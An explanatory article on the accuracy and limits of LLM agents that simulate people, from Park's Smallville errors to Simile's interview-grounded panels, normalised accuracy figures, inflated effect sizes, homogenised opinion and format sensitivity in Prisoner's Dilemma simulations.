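Even an honestly labelled simulation can be wrong, and the harm begins when someone acts on the error. The 2023 paper lists errors and over-reliance as separate risks, but they are easier to judge together, because a wrong guess about what customers want does little damage if the designer then asks them.

Park and colleagues illustrated the danger of errors with the example of a household system that misreads what its user wants. Their agents lived in a video game, Smallville, which is a safe place to see what kinds of mistakes agents make.

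### Smallville's mistakes

Some mistakes came from incomplete memory retrieval. Tom told an interviewer that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but also that he wasn't sure there was a party. The software had retrieved his memory of planning the discussion but not of hearing about the party.

Other characters added details that nobody had told them. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by an eighteenth-century economist of the same name. That detail came from the language model's general knowledge, though Yuriko should have known only what she had learned in her own life. Complete inventions were rare. When the researchers asked characters whether they knew one another, 6 of 453 answers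 were hallucinated.

Characters also misjudged places. A few walked into shops after closing time at five. Some entered an occupied single-person bathroom in the college dormitory, because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Park and his co-authors thought clearer descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would probably fix this.

The same mistakes would matter more in a home. A system that retrieved the plan for a school trip but not the message cancelling it would get the children ready anyway. Invented details may be the hardest mistakes to notice, because they sound as plausible as true ones.

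Park gave Latent Space a milder example, an assistant that orders Hawaiian pizza for someone who dislikes pineapple. A more accurate model of the user should reduce such errors, but it also gives people more reason to trust the model without checking.

### How the rule on replacing people changed

In 2023, Park and colleagues wrote that agents should "never be a substitute" for hearing from real people, though designers could use them for early prototypes and for difficult or risky tests. The rule applied no matter how accurate the agents became, because its aim was to involve the people a design affects.

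By May 2025, Park and his colleagues' answer depended on how accurate the simulation was. In their policy brief, they warned against relying on agents "when simulation accuracy is low" and told policymakers not to use them beyond the applications that researchers had validated. They called for tools that show when a simulation can be trusted, and urged policymakers to be critical of analyses that overclaim. But they suggested that agents could help estimate the average answers to questions being considered for a national survey.

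Park went further in August 2026, speaking as head of Simile. He told Latent Space that much of the demand comes from places where organisations have historically used human panels (groups of people who answer surveys), which "we can now replace with agents". He immediately added that "this is not replacing human panel", because Simile grounds its simulations in real people who have consented to take part.

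Park argues that without simulations, organisations usually ask nobody. They make many decisions and would like to say they consulted their users, but they rarely do, because reaching people is slow and expensive and most people aren't available. He said he would never answer 1,000 survey questions for one company, even if he wanted to. A simulation can answer them, so that people's views are represented in decisions about them.

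Simile's work with CVS fits this account. Park said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale* that a CVS senior vice-president had read the study of 1,052 people and got in touch because the company could ask real customers only a limited number of questions. Park is more cautious about politics, where he wants guardrails first, and he told Sequoia Capital that Simile is not currently simulating elections.

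The argument is persuasive when nobody would otherwise have asked real people. But Park's first remark was about places that already used panels, where an agent answers a question in a person's place. He also told Latent Space that the best way to introduce a technology is often to replace an existing budget or make something more efficient, although he expects its long-term value to come from better decisions. Grounding an agent in an interview doesn't make asking it the same as asking the person. Someone who told an interviewer her life story has not given her opinion of a new pharmacy app, and her agent has no record of the trouble she had with the old one last week.

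So the rule changed from a ban to a test of accuracy. Park now sells a service that the 2023 wording would largely rule out. The three statements come from different groups of people, which may explain part of the change. In the November 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues are again more cautious. They say anyone who needs accurate effect sizes, results for subgroups or the spread of opinion in a population must first check that the simulation gets those right.

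### What "85% as accurate" means

Park's best-known evidence is that agents built from interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched themselves. The 2024 version of the study used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The agents chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time:

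*normalised accuracy = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85*

Dividing by people's own consistency is fair, because a simulation can't be expected to match people's answers more consistently than they match their own. But the result is easy to misread. One of the Latent Space hosts called it "85 percent accuracy", although the agents got about three answers in ten wrong.

The November 2026 revision has new figures. Park and colleagues replaced the older model GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that closely resembled ones from the interviews, which left 150. For comparison, they also added a method that uses no information about the individual and always guesses the most common answer. The last two columns below are calculated from their raw figures.

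| Basis for the prediction | Raw agreement | Normalised accuracy | Progress from commonest answer to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics alone | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer earns a normalised accuracy of 75%, so a score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The last column is a better guide to how well the simulation captures individuals. By that measure, using an interview gets the simulation halfway to matching a person's own consistency, while demographics add almost nothing. This supports Park's view that a company has to collect data from real people and can't just ask a chatbot to play a 34-year-old woman from a big city. The change from 85% to 87% is weak evidence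 of progress, since both the model and the questions changed.

The agents succeed partly through simple retrieval. The interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. If someone mentions being a student, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Simile may not need two-hour interviews to get this information. Park told Sequoia Capital about the problem of choosing the best questions to ask someone in 15 minutes. In the Stanford study, agents built from a fifth of each interview lost little accuracy.

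More data does not always help, however. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that adding voter records, information about people's attitudes and a better model improved predictions of how people would vote in the 2026 midterms but worsened predictions of Donald Trump's approval rating. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Park and four of his co-authors have an interest in the opposite result, because they founded or hold shares in companies that simulate people.

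### Behaviour and the size of effects

The simulations did worst at predicting what people do with money. Participants played five economic games for real payments, including one in which a player decides how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices differed from the real ones by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information the model had. Giving the model interviews or surveys therefore brought no gain over predicting the average choice for everyone, which was off by 0.28. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

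Park and colleagues trace this to "hyper-rationality", a tendency to choose whatever earns the most. Park makes a similar diagnosis of leading commercial models. Developers train them to reason well, but he told Latent Space that he wants models "as dumb as I am". Simile trains its own models partly on experiments in which people's choices have real consequences. That may help, but when the researchers at Stanford gave a smaller model further training on participants' answers, it became too generous instead of too selfish.

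The simulations also exaggerated experimental effects. The researchers ran five experiments on both the participants and their simulations, and measured each effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Simulations based on demographics inflated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Basing them on interviews and surveys together reduced this to 4.9, which is still far too large for planning a study.

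Suppose a health researcher wants to test a new reminder message and uses a simulation to decide how many people to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is:

*n per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²*

If the true effect is 0.30, the researcher needs about 175 people in each group. If a simulation inflates the effect by a factor of 4.9, to 1.47, the formula gives only 8 per group. A study that small would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the real effect, and the researcher might abandon a message that works. Park and colleagues also warn that sample sizes based on simulations will be too small.

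The simulations were much better at ranking effects. When they used both interviews and surveys, simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92 across the five experiments, though five is a small number. In one experiment, on people's willingness to harm dehumanised others, the real effect was close to zero. Simulations based on interviews, with or without surveys, showed no significant effect either. Those based on demographics showed a significant effect, and those based on surveys alone showed one in the opposite direction.

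These results weaken one of Park's arguments for simulation. A Latent Space host asked why anyone would pay for a simulation when they can already guess whether a decision will be popular. Park replied that people often struggle to judge how large a reaction will be. But the Stanford simulations got size badly wrong, so his answer depends on Simile's own models doing much better.

### Making people too alike

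A simulation can predict many individuals correctly and still misrepresent the public. For example, predicting that each person will give the most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time, yet it would make everyone in the country appear to agree on every question.

Real simulations have a milder version of this fault. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral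 research* (Gupta, 2026) describes another study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they represented.

The Stanford study suggests that richer data helps with this. With demographics alone, the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the real spread, and interviews and surveys raised it to 87%. The simulations also overstated how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in simulations based on the richer data.

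Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation resembled its own person or a generic respondent. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the actual person rose to 73%.

The evidence on fairness between groups is more mixed than it first appeared. In the 2025 policy brief, Park and colleagues said that basing agents on interviews rather than demographics consistently reduced bias. In the revised study, interviews alone did not significantly narrow the gap in accuracy between political groups, and they widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 percentage points. Adding surveys narrowed the political gap from 7.9 points to 5.2, about the same as the difference in how consistently those groups repeated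 their own answers. A company that relied on the earlier finding would have reason to recheck its simulations.

### When a change of format changes the result

Simulation results can also depend on choices that seem too small to matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can earn more by betraying a partner who cooperates. Switching the description of the same strategic player between a paragraph and a bulleted list changed the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points in one model and by only 1 point in another.

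In a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with one format and 23.0% with another. The largest shift caused by format ranged from 7.7 to 77.7 points across four models. Three of the four were more sensitive to format when agents interacted, and the fourth was less sensitive. The same format change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points when two agents played each other.

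Errors can build up when agents interact. Park told Sequoia Capital that some simulations, such as a social network that always develops a few well-connected hubs, converge on the same outcome despite small errors. Others diverge, and for those he suggests running the simulation perhaps 100 times and counting how often each outcome occurs. That would measure the effect of chance but would not catch the problem that Ye and colleagues found. They ran each format 30 times, and the difference became visible only when they changed the format.

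Their players were generic strategists, not simulations of interviewed people, so the results don't show that Park's agents are equally fragile. When Park and colleagues tried several prompts on 64 participants, accuracy did not differ between the prompts. Answering a survey alone is probably a more stable task than negotiating with another agent. Fragility is a greater worry for Simile's more ambitious products, such as simulated earnings calls, in which many agents respond to one another.

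### How much accuracy is enough?

Supporters of simulation can reply that the distortions are shrinking. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, and using interviews and surveys reduced seven of them, closing the gap between demographic simulations and real people by a median of 53.5%. The smaller model they trained on participants' answers closed the gap by 69%. Neither method eliminated the distortions, but the results suggest that better data and training can reduce them further.

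They can also point out that an early test needs less accuracy than a final decision. Park told Sequoia Capital that customers who now test five to ten ideas would like to test 1,000 across 1,000 different groups. If a simulation ranks ideas fairly well, a company can use it to choose the best ten to test on real people. Ye and colleagues similarly ask for only modest checks when researchers use a simulation to come up with a hypothesis, stronger ones when they use it to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it guides policy.

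Simile measures how far simulated answers differ from real ones using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages. Park considers a distance below 0.15 strong evidence for making a decision. But a simulation can meet that standard and still predict the wrong winner. If 43% of real customers prefer a new design to the old one and the simulation predicts 57%, the distance is 0.14. The standard may be good enough for discarding a very unpopular idea, but it is too loose for choosing between options with similar support.

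Screening ideas with a simulation can also eliminate good ones. If the simulation's predictions about Black adults are wrong, as Pew's were, a company may discard a product that many of them would have liked. A later test with real people would not reveal the mistake, because it would include only the ideas that passed the screening. The company could reduce this risk by also testing a random sample of the rejected ideas.

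Polling organisations differ on how to use simulated answers. Deane (2026) says in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that only real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not create synthetic public opinion. Gallup, Simile's partner, sees more potential in using simulated answers to refine questions and test a questionnaire before people receive it. This use is close to the early prototyping that the 2023 rule allowed.

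The 2023 rule also allowed simulations of situations too dangerous to test on people, and one university has used agents in this way. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with the university's emergency team on a simulated graduation ceremony that grew to 13,000 agents. The researchers began with scenarios that the team could check against real events, and revised the simulation based on its feedback. The team used the results to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and plans for the site, but did not treat them as forecasts, and its own staff remained responsible for the decisions.
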